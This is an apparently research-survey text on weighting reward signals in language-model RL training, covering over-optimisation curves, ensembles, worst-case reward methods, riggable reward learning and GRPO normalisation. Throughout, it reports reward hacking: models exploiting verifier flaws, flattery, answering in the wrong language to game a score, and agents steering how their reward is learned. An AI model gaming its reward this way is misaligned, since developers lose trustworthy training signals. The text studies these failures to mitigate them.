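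*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping has this effect but argues that it strengthened memory. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated ten-step calculations, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation because it estimates that the bias is too small to guide learning, and because some models outside the Qwen family also improved. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports gains from training without correct answers, even with clipping switched off. However, it rewarded suitable formatting and length, which carry some information about an answer's quality, so it doesn't settle whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards.

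Memorisation best explains the difference between old and new problems, but it doesn't easily explain gains in other families. Whatever the cause, an improvement after training on a signal doesn't prove that the signal is faithful. Developers can check by running the same training with random rewards and comparing the results on problems written after the model's training data was collected.

### Weighting signals by their noise

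If several signals measure the same thing and differ only in independent noise, the most precise weighted average weights each in proportion to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of its noise. For two signals with variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. If the signals also differ in faithfulness, b, the weights are proportional to b/σ², as in the formula without manipulation.

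Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, use a related idea to combine ratings for ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping. A large Llama model rated the answers in about 70,000 pairs on each rule, and a smaller model learned to predict those ratings. For each rule, the researchers calculated the entropy of the ratings,

H = −Σ p·log p,

where p is the share of answers that received a given rating. Entropy is zero if all the ratings are the same and highest if every rating is equally common. A rule's weight is proportional to exp(−H/2). For example, a rule that uses five ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. One that gives 90% of answers the same rating and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.46 and gets 1.8 times the weight.

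Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the entropy weights were 88.5% accurate, versus 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, the overall gain over equal weights was larger, from 77.7% to 83.1%.

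Entropy, however, measures how much a rule's ratings vary, not how often they are wrong. A rule that correctly rates half the answers good and half bad has an entropy of 0.69, while a rule that gives every answer the same rating has an entropy of zero and gets more weight, even though it can't tell any answers apart. Li and colleagues prove that optimising the weights would give almost none to a rule that fails to rate better answers higher, but only their data for ten rules links high entropy to such uninformative rules. Scoring the same answers again would show whether a rule's ratings vary because the answers differ or because the rater is inconsistent.

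The researchers also tested their weights only on fixed pairs of answers, without training a model to raise the combined score. In such training, a model can exploit a signal even if its scores are consistent. An inverse-variance rule that estimated σ² by rescoring answers would give all the weight to the reward model in the running example, because that model's scores never vary. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark with a deterministic checker that tested only whether a model labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of hard tasks, one model learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them.

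An inconsistent error can do less harm than a consistent one. When Egashira and colleagues changed their verifier so that it wrongly passed answers containing "python" only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the error and did almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A wrong answer containing the word now earned less on average than a right one. If signals were weighted only by how consistently they score the same answer, the version that always passed "python" would look more reliable and get the larger weight.

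## Learned reward models and weights that go out of date

Developers usually train a reward model once and leave it unchanged while the language model trains against it. The reward model's mistakes therefore stay the same, and how much they matter depends on what the language model writes. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those in the comparisons it learned from, but training moves the language model towards whatever scores highest. As this happens, the reward model's faithfulness tends to fall and its manipulability to rise, so a weight that is right at the start of a run can be wrong by the end.

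For example, longer answers in the comparisons may nearly always be better because they are more complete, so the reward model learns to favour length. Once the language model writes answers longer than any in the comparisons, the extra length stops helping people but still earns reward.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this problem grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the large one to track real quality.

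They describe real quality R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

Best-of-n means keeping the highest-scoring of n answers. R is zero for the starting model, α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. α and β both depend on the reward model's size and training data.

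For best-of-n, each further unit of d adds α − 2βd to real quality. This gain falls to zero at d = α/2β, where quality peaks at α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the highest score.) The distance can be calculated from the number of answers, n, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

These curves show how quickly a weight can go out of date. Suppose that α is 1, β is 0.2, and the reward model's score rises by 1.2 for every unit of d. Suppose also that its faithfulness stays at 1.0, as in the running example, and that the other two signals don't change. We can then use the earlier estimate of manipulability, m = √(b · gap / ΔQ), as an approximation at each distance.

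| d | Answers to choose from | Rise in real quality per unit of d | Estimate of m | Reward model's share of the weight on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 35% |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 2 | about 150 | 0.2 | 2.24 | 3% |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 0 | no upper limit | 0% |

In the running example, the value m = 0.8 would be right only near d = 0.67. A developer who set the weight at the start and kept it would give the reward model more than ten times its proper share by d = 2. The steady rise in the score is a simplification, because Gao and colleagues found that straight lines fitted their reward models' scores poorly.

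In reinforcement learning, quality peaks at the distance d where log d = α/β − 1, then declines more gently than in best-of-n. The model has 85% of the maximum gain at half the peak distance and 61% at twice the peak distance, whereas best-of-n has no gain left at twice its own peak distance. If developers know the peak only to within a factor of two, they therefore lose less by stopping too early than by stopping too late.

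Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve describes averages, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", and the best of 100 was a description of a tornado. The best of 30,000, about potholes, was good again.

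Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in real quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Under the usual assumptions, independent random errors could not have caused it, because they only make real quality rise more slowly than the score, as in the earlier example of 16 answers with noisy scores.

In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and gave no better quality at any given distance, so it didn't solve the problem. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and quality peaked at almost the same distance. This is reassuring only for models of that period, because the researchers say that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that the curves may not hold once models can. The checkpoints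 of o3 that responded to beliefs about their grader suggest that some later models can.

### What later work confirms and revises

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve had half the error of a quadratic one when GPT-4's judgments were used as a proxy for real quality. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues still treat the decline in quality at high KL divergence as inevitable when a model is optimised aggressively against an imperfect reward.

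The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating training as a choice among answers whose real quality varies randomly:

gain in real quality ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of real quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K helps only until it reaches about log(pM), which is 6.9 if pM is 1,000 and 13.8 if pM is a million. A thousand times as many comparisons thus allows only twice the KL divergence and about 41% more improvement. Collecting more comparisons therefore delays the point at which a weight goes out of date, but the delay grows slowly.

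To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But log M explained 99.0%, so that model's results are hardly evidence for the square root. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. However, they used the rewards only to select or reweight answers a language model had already written, never to train one. Their formula also sets an upper limit on the gain and doesn't predict how much quality falls once training goes too far.

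Distance from the starting model may be the wrong thing to monitor. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove that several preference-training methods can fail even if the model stays close to where it started. In their example, the data cover a good answer thoroughly but contain only one comparison with a poor one. If the real gap between the two answers is 1, then under the standard model of human preferences there is a 27% chance that a rater prefers the poor answer. If the rater does, training raises the probability of the poor answer because of that single label. They show that such failures can lower quality by at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of about 10% or more. Their proof covers training directly on preference pairs, but a separate reward model fitted to the same data would have just as little evidence about the poor answer.

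### Sums of reward models

When a reward adds up the scores of several reward models, each score can stop being useful at a different time. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the score at which this happens the proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two scores as the reward. One, METEOR, measures how closely a reply's wording matches that of a reference reply. The other checks whether both replies have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for real quality, the researchers used an average of other measures of wording and variety.

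Training on either score alone first raised this measure and then lowered it. The researchers fitted a surface to the results of all these runs to find the best combination of the two scores. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the points they found for each score separately.

A simple invented case shows why the points can shift. Let x and y be the amounts by which two reward models' scores have risen, and suppose that

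real quality = x + y − x²/2 − y²/2 − x·y/2.

The last term represents a shared weakness, such as padding that raises both scores. When either score is zero, quality peaks with the other at 1. But raising both to 1 gives a quality of 0.5, the same as raising only one. Quality is highest, at 0.67, when both scores are 2/3. A developer who measured the two limits separately would therefore train too far on both. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift in their own experiment to correlation between the scores, but they tested only one pair and didn't vary the correlation, so it is uncertain how much of the shift correlation explains.

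They used the proxy points as targets. The model had to stay as close as possible to its starting point while bringing each score to its target, and the weights changed during training according to

change in weight ∝ target − current score.

A score below its target gains weight, and one above it loses weight. In the version that did best, weights could fall as low as −1, so training could push an excessive score back down. (Setting limits like this is also a general way to design a reward.)

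Two of the three versions that used the proxy points as limits, including this one, beat fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten runs to tune the fixed weights, as many as they used to find the targets. The third version had the model maximise both scores up to their limits and did worse, probably because training became unstable. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low reduced final quality, and so did measuring the target for each score separately. The researchers also tuned settings for 128,000 training steps and then trained for three times as long. The changing weights held up better than the fixed ones, which is direct evidence that a fixed weight can suit one length of training and not another.

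Finding the targets normally takes several complete runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted them during a single run by regularly checking real quality, and got strong results with much less compute. They concede that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. They note that their method guarantees good results only for the average of the weights and models over a run, not for the final ones. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) claims the stronger guarantee for a related method.

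The evidence comes from one small model and an artificial quality measure, which the researchers chose because it would show over-optimisation, not because it matched human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the approach with a modern kind of reward model, repeating the search for the proxy point several times and keeping the most cautious result. A target measured with one optimisation method may also be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same reward-model score, reinforcement learning at first gave lower real quality than best-of-n, but later reached a higher peak.

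### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Another approach is to make the reward model harder to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and optimising conservatively against the group, for example by using their average score minus a penalty for how much their scores differ. Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds should give similar scores to familiar answers and more varied scores to strange ones.

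The following invented scores show what this can and can't catch. The penalty is one standard deviation of the five scores.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Average minus penalty | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6.0, 6.2, 5.8, 6.1, 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Contains an odd phrase | 9, 7, 5, 8, 4 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 4 |
| Flattering | 7.0, 7.2, 6.8, 7.1, 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4 |

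The penalty correctly puts the odd answer below the sound one. It does almost nothing about flattery, because all five reward models learned from the same human labels to score flattery highly. Taking the lowest of the five scores instead of the average would give the same ranking.

Adding more reward models can't remove a shared error. If the errors of k reward models each have variance v and a correlation of ρ with one another, the error in their average has the variance

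v·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the correlation is 0.44, as estimated earlier for judge models, five reward models would reduce the variance to 55% of v, and adding more could not bring it below 44%. Their disagreement reveals only the part of the error they don't share. An ensemble therefore justifies a larger weight when the main danger is strange answers, but not when it is a habit that human raters also like.

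The one direct comparison in recent work is discouraging. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) used a reward model with 70 million parameters to provide the reward and one with 8 billion to represent real quality. An ensemble improved real quality only a little over the starting model.

A single reward model can also be trained to score cautiously. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes training it against a policy that repeatedly picks the highest-scoring of several answers. The reward model learns to score those picks lower while still predicting the human comparisons. This can expose answers that every model in an ensemble would overrate, but it doesn't help where the human comparisons favour the wrong answer.

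Rashidinejad and Tian point out that a good answer with little coverage in the data can look bad by chance, so training may steer the model away from something it already did well. Penalizing unfamiliar answers as a precaution would make this worse. In the running example, the reward model might give a low score to an unusually clear explanation because nobody had written one like it before.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

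Liu and colleagues consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the training reward on the starting model's outputs, instead of measuring disagreement. They then look for the model that does best under the least favourable of these rewards.

Let P be the rise in the training reward, measured in standard deviations of the starting model's scores. Let χ² be a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved, which penalises moves towards rare behaviour especially heavily. They prove that

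real improvement ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²),

with real improvement in standard deviations of the true reward. The first term credits the model for a higher training reward in proportion to the correlation. The second subtracts for movement that the higher reward doesn't account for, since a hidden flaw could make such movement harmful.

Suppose the reward has risen by one standard deviation and χ² is 1.5. With a correlation of 0.9, real quality must have improved by at least 0.59. With 0.7 the minimum is 0.20, and with 0.4 it is −0.25, so the model may have got worse. Improvement is no longer guaranteed here once the correlation drops below 0.58. The 0.27 that Landesberg found for GPT-5's grades within prompts would be far too low to guarantee it.

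The method improves on a fixed KL limit by tying the permitted movement to how well the reward tracks quality. Developers measure this correlation on the starting model's answers, where a trusted check is easiest to carry out, so they don't need to update it constantly. But the correlation gives no information about completely new behaviour that training produces, so the guarantee applies only to behaviour that the starting model sometimes shows.

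Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training. It beat an earlier method in the worst case and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst case in these tests used the same assumed correlation as the training, so the comparison favours the new method. They had to try several correlations and keep the one with the best worst-case result, and they acknowledge that there is no known principled way to choose one. For the language model, they used 0.4.

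One variant treats the weights as uncertain. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and trains for the least favourable set of weights consistent with the correlation. Developers can use the resulting weights to see which features the trained model is most likely to neglect or exploit. The variant worked better than the general method when the list of features was right, but lost its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from the list. The researchers didn't use it for the language model, whose reward had only one component.

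### Limiting the exposure

A much simpler response is to use the reward model only briefly. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied on rule-based checks of mathematics and code. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the developers kept neural reward models out of this large-scale stage to prevent reward hacking. They added preference scores for helpfulness and safety only in the final stage of reinforcement learning, alongside the rule-based rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable signal ran for only "hundreds of steps".

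This makes the weight zero for most of the training, then positive for a short time. The curves by Gao and colleagues provide some support for this approach. In their experiments without a KL penalty, the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so halving the steps would about halve d. Someone who planned to stop at the peak could train for half as long and still get about 85% of the gain. But DeepSeek's choice doesn't show how much reward hacking the short exposure prevented, because that would take a comparison with a longer run. A few hundred steps may also be too many if the learning rate is high or the reward model is poor.

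### Retraining the reward model

Developers who want to train for longer can collect comparisons of the language model's current answers and fit a new reward model to them. This addresses the main cause of the decline, because the new data cover the answers that the old reward model misjudged. For example, if the language model has learned to pad its answers, raters can mark the padded ones down.

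Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If k rounds divide the total distance d equally, then

R = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

Retraining thus adds β·d·log k. At the distance where the gain from a single reward model would peak, this multiplies the gain by 1 + log k, or about 2.4 for four rounds. The formula can't hold for very many rounds, since it would predict unlimited improvement from ever smaller steps. In the formula, retraining also leaves α unchanged, so any error that only slows improvement remains. The researchers didn't test these predictions, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) still found no systematic study of over-optimisation in repeated training.

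Rounds of comparisons are probably not equally useful, because the model produces the answers that raters compare. If half of its answers contain flattery, about half of random pairs will have one answer with flattery and one without, which lets raters show which they prefer. If 99% contain flattery, only about 2% of pairs will. The habit is therefore hard to correct when it is most widespread. Developers can reduce this problem by adding answers from earlier versions of the model to the comparisons.

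Fresh labels don't help if the raters make the same mistake as the old reward model. For example, a new reward model trained on judgments like those in the experiments by Wen and colleagues would score the persuasive style even higher.

### When a model can influence what it will be rewarded for

So far the model has affected the next reward model only through its habits. A model that planned ahead could also try to steer the learning process towards a reward that is easy to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this is possible for an agent that learns what its reward is while already trying to maximise it.

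In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. How much the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on what it knows about the parents.

| What the child knows | What the choice of parent does | Term in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The parents always agree | Reveals a fact that the child can't change | Uninfluenceable |
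| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | May change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |

In the last case the child asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her lost it 1 point under either goal, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The child would then be accepting a guaranteed loss to get the easier goal.

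A simulated agent in a small grid also avoided learning its correct goal. Both parents would have answered "doctor", and the agent had this information, but its reward stayed an even mixture of the two goals as long as it asked neither of them. It went straight for the banker's money, for an expected reward of 4.9. It earned −0.1 when scored by the correct goal, while an agent that accepted the parents' answer earned 0.9.

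Unriggable processes are safer but can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose colour depends on a coin toss. Before the toss, the player can choose to be rewarded when its opponent wins. This doesn't change the odds that the reward will favour white, so the process is still unriggable, but the player will choose it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

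Only an uninfluenceable process, in which the correct reward is a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not alter, rules out both problems. In principle, developers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what the process would have concluded if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. For example, they could define the reward as what people would have written down if nobody had ever switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but that note would no longer be evidence about its reward.

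Retraining a reward model meets this condition only if every source of labels applies the same standard. If careful reviewers and easily flattered users both rate the running example's assistant, it matters which group rates more of its answers only when their verdicts differ. In that case, behaviour that attracts ratings from the easily flattered users shifts the next reward model in the assistant's favour, much as the child does by asking the mother. Developers can limit this by deciding in advance who rates which answers and how much each group's ratings count.

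To apply the counterfactual solution strictly, developers would have to collect comparisons only from a fixed earlier model, but these would not cover the current model's new behavior, which is the reason for retraining. Armstrong and colleagues themselves conclude that a process humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers therefore have to accept some influence from the model if they want to be able to correct mistakes.

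How much this matters today depends on how far ahead models plan. The agent in the paper knows how its reward will be learned and tries to maximise the final result. Ordinary training rewards a language model for its current answers under the current reward model, so the language model has no direct incentive to shape the next reward model. The evidence that models reason about their graders makes such planning more plausible, but the planning itself is still conjecture.

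The same issue arises when developers revise the weights during training. If they raise a signal's weight whenever it seems to agree with quality on the latest answers, the model's behaviour affects the weights as well as the scores. Frankel and Kartik's result on refitting implies that weights fitted to such data will usually be too high, even if the model does not plan to influence them.

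## From the weights chosen to the influence each signal has

The formula gives each signal a nominal weight. A signal's effective weight, its share of influence on the model's updates, also depends on how much its scores vary among the answers to a prompt. A signal that gives every answer the same score has no influence, whatever its weight, while one whose scores range from −10 to 10 can outweigh the others even at a small weight.

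### How GRPO combines the signals

Standard GRPO adds one step to the simple calculation of the advantage given earlier. It also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, meaning all the answers to the same prompt:

advantage of answer k = (R_k − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Each R is already a weighted sum, so a signal's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores within the group. The division applies the same factor to every signal, so it can't restore the balance.

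Suppose the developers in the running example use weights of 0.77 for the hidden tests and 0.18 for the reward model. One answer's code passes 90% of the tests. A second answer's code passes only 30%, but the reward model scores that answer 3 points higher because of its confident explanation. The first answer's lead on the tests is worth 0.77 · 0.6 ≈ 0.46, which is less than the second answer's lead of 0.18 · 3 = 0.54 on the reward model. Training therefore favours the worse code, even though the tests have more than four times the weight.

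The division also hides how close the scores were. With two answers, it keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. A lead of 0.08 then causes as large an update as a lead of 8.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a signal's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For large groups,

correlation of signal i with the advantage = (s_i² + X_i) / (s · s_i),

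where s_i is the signal's spread after weighting, s is the spread of the total reward, and X_i is the sum of the signal's covariances with the other weighted signals. If the signals are uncorrelated, X_i is zero and the correlation is s_i/s. Its square is then the signal's share of the variance of the reward.

If the signals are correlated, a high value doesn't necessarily mean that a signal drives the updates. Even a signal with almost no weight correlates with the advantage if its scores rise and fall with those of a heavily weighted one. Developers should also look at s_i.

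### Weights belong to units

Suppose the developers estimated faithfulness, manipulability and noise after scaling every signal to a spread of 1, and got weights in the proportions 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05 from the formula. They then apply those weights to the raw scores, which have spreads of 0.3, 2.0 and 0.5. If the signals are uncorrelated, this is the result:

| Signal | Weight | Raw spread | Weight × raw spread | Share of variance with raw scores | Share of variance after rescaling | Correct weight for raw scores |
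|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden tests | 0.77 | 0.3 | 0.231 | 29% | 94% | 2.57 |
| B, reward model | 0.18 | 2.0 | 0.360 | 71% | 5% | 0.09 |
| C, users' thumbs | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.10 |

The developers gave the reward model a small weight because it is easy to game, yet it has become the main influence on training. Rescaling raises the tests' share of the variance from 29% to 94%. (That is more than 77% because variance depends on the square of the weight.)

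A weight of 0.77 here means 0.77 per standard deviation of the test scores. To use it on raw scores, the developers divide it by that standard deviation, which gives the last column. If they later report test results from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, they have to divide the raw-score weight by another 100.

The formula makes this conversion automatically if its inputs are measured on the scores used in training. Multiplying a signal by 10 multiplies b and m by 10 and the noise variance by 100, so the weight falls to a tenth of its value and the signal's influence stays the same. The error occurs when developers measure these properties on one scale and train on another, or replace a reward model and keep the old weight.

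The relevant spread is the spread within prompts. For the GPT-5 grades that Landesberg studied, this was about half the overall spread, so dividing by the overall spread would give such a signal about half its intended influence.

### Experiments with unequal spreads

Ichihara and colleagues propose dividing each signal by its own spread within the group before adding them. If the n signals are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√n with the advantage, which is 0.58 for three signals.

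They first tested this on a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a program repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, in this case 50. Each of the three rewards was the value of the chosen option plus random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The researchers also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the two conflict. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO improved all three and found a better policy sooner.

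If the program tries every option equally often, real differences between options make up about 9% of the variance in the plain sum and 84% after equalising. Equalising helped this much because the signal with the largest spread was also the noisiest. It was still far from the best weighting, since the most precise reward alone would reach 99%.

The researchers then trained small language models to translate from English into Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score had the larger spread in the only training run for which they show it. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's.

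| Model | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO had learned to answer in simple English, which received nearly full marks on the Japanese readability score. Two other models also had higher win rates with MO-GRPO than with GRPO (76.8% against 66.0%, and 88.8% against 53.0%). Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that they did no human evaluation.

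Repairing the faulty score worked about as well as changing the weights. When the same Llama model was trained with GRPO to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese. A large penalty for using the wrong language reduced this to 1.2% and raised GRPO's win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO's win rate was 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it. Its better scaling made the flaw in the readability score much less harmful, but without the penalty, 5.6% of the outputs still weren't in Chinese.

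### GDPO and mixed results

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each signal separately within the group. It then normalises the sum across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more signals doesn't make the updates larger.

The GDPO paper mainly argues that GRPO loses information. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail signals and two answers, one of which fails both checks. GRPO gives the pair advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the better answer passes one check or both. GDPO normalises each signal separately, so before its final step the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 if the better answer passes one check, and 1.41 and −1.41 if it passes both. The paper also claims that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three answers that each pass exactly one of the two checks. This is wrong when the weights are equal, because the two normalised signals cancel exactly and every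 advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

In their experiments, GDPO usually did better:

- **Tool use.** Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs had the correct format, compared with 76.3%.
- **Mathematics.** A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% of problems from the AIME competition, compared with 23.1% for GRPO, and exceeded the length limit less often. The untrained model had solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were too long.
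- **Code.** With two signals, the share of tests passed rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points compared with GRPO. With three, it hardly changed, but there were fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

Other groups got less consistent results. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four coding models. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. In tool-use experiments, *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found GDPO better than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but worse on a 3-billion-parameter one. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then gradually fell with a plain sum.

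In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report the result most unfavourable to GDPO. They trained models on correctness and length. GDPO averaged 13.4% accuracy in mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model and 14.7% with an 8-billion-parameter one, while a plain weighted sum reached 39.0% and 46.3%. GDPO's answers nearly always met the length limit, so the models had apparently learned to give short answers rather than correct ones.

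These researchers were promoting a rival method. They also tested separate normalisation without the final step across the batch, and it reached 38.8% and 45.4%, almost the same as the plain sum. The final step mostly multiplies all the advantages in a batch by a common factor, so it is surprising that adding it would lower the scores by 25 points or more. An unstable training run may explain the gap better than separate normalisation does.

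*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalisation is still an implicit choice of weights, which makes the disagreement less surprising. Separate normalisation weights the signals equally, while a plain sum weights them by their raw spreads, and either may suit a particular task better. Ichihara and colleagues concede that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability. They suggest multiplying each normalised signal by a weight that reflects confidence in it, which the formula for the weights can provide.

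### When a small weight makes little difference

Even when signals are on a common scale, lowering the weight of one may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a weight of 1 on correctness and weights from 1.0 to 0.25 on staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME problems by at most 1.3 points, with either GRPO or GDPO. The answers became clearly less brief only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one reward is much easier than another, a model often maximises the easier one regardless of its weight.

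A model can shorten its answers almost at will, but it can't become correct at will. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length score was close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. A small weight slows this down, but over hundreds of steps even a weak incentive can be enough to change an easy habit. The formula for the weights allows for some of this through its penalty on manipulability, so the appropriate weight for a very easy signal may be much smaller than the values developers usually try. (Liu and colleagues got more predictable results by rewarding brevity only in correct answers.)

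Separate normalisation can make the problem worse. If only one of 16 answers is over the limit, its normalised length score is nearly −4, while a wrong answer in a group where half are right scores only −1 for correctness. At a length weight of 0.5, being too long is still penalised about twice as much as being wrong. At 0.25, the two penalties are about equal. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO doesn't have this effect and was also insensitive to the weight.

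### The case against equalising

Dividing a signal by its spread in each group removes information about how much the answers differ. Suppose that seven of eight answers pass every hidden test and the eighth passes 98%, because one test depends on timing. The eighth answer's normalised score is −2.65, the same as if it had failed every test. At a weight of 0.77, this accident lowers the answer's total by 2.0 points, while scoring one standard deviation higher on the reward model would raise it by only 0.18.

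He and colleagues give a similar example in which a signal that the model has already mastered varies randomly by only ±0.05. Normalising each signal separately enlarges this variation to ±1.41, almost as much as the ±1.73 of an informative signal, and reverses the order of two answers. They also show that a plain sum can fail in this way if the useful signal has a small range.

Equalising the signals' influence can also leave training with little effect. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to score long answers higher with a score for staying close to a reference length. With MO-GRPO, the Llama model's reward-model score went from 5.26 to 5.28, and its length score stayed at 0.42. They consider this the right outcome when two important signals conflict. But if developers have reason to trust one signal more, equalising doesn't take that into account.

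A safer option is to measure each signal's typical spread among answers to the same prompt, using a large sample, and always divide the signal by that fixed number. With a spread of 0.3 for the hidden tests, the timing failure would lower the answer's score by only 0.04. Ichihara and colleagues tried a similar method, estimating means and spreads once from older translation data. It also prevented the reward hacking but gave slightly worse results than MO-GRPO. They infer that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. They also warn that the spread differs between kinds of text, which can make training unstable. Developers would therefore need separate values for code and advice.

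Even when each signal is scaled by a fixed spread, GRPO still divides the total reward by its spread within each group of answers. If every answer to a coding prompt passes every test, the tests contribute nothing to the advantage, and the reward model supplies 93% of the remaining variance, even with correctly scaled weights. GRPO then enlarges the remaining differences to a full-sized update, so a given difference in the reward model's score has about four times the effect it would have if the tests also varied. As the assistant gets better at passing tests, more of its training on code comes from the reward model, which is easier to game than the tests. GDPO limits this by doing its final division across the whole batch, although it still enlarges small differences within each signal.

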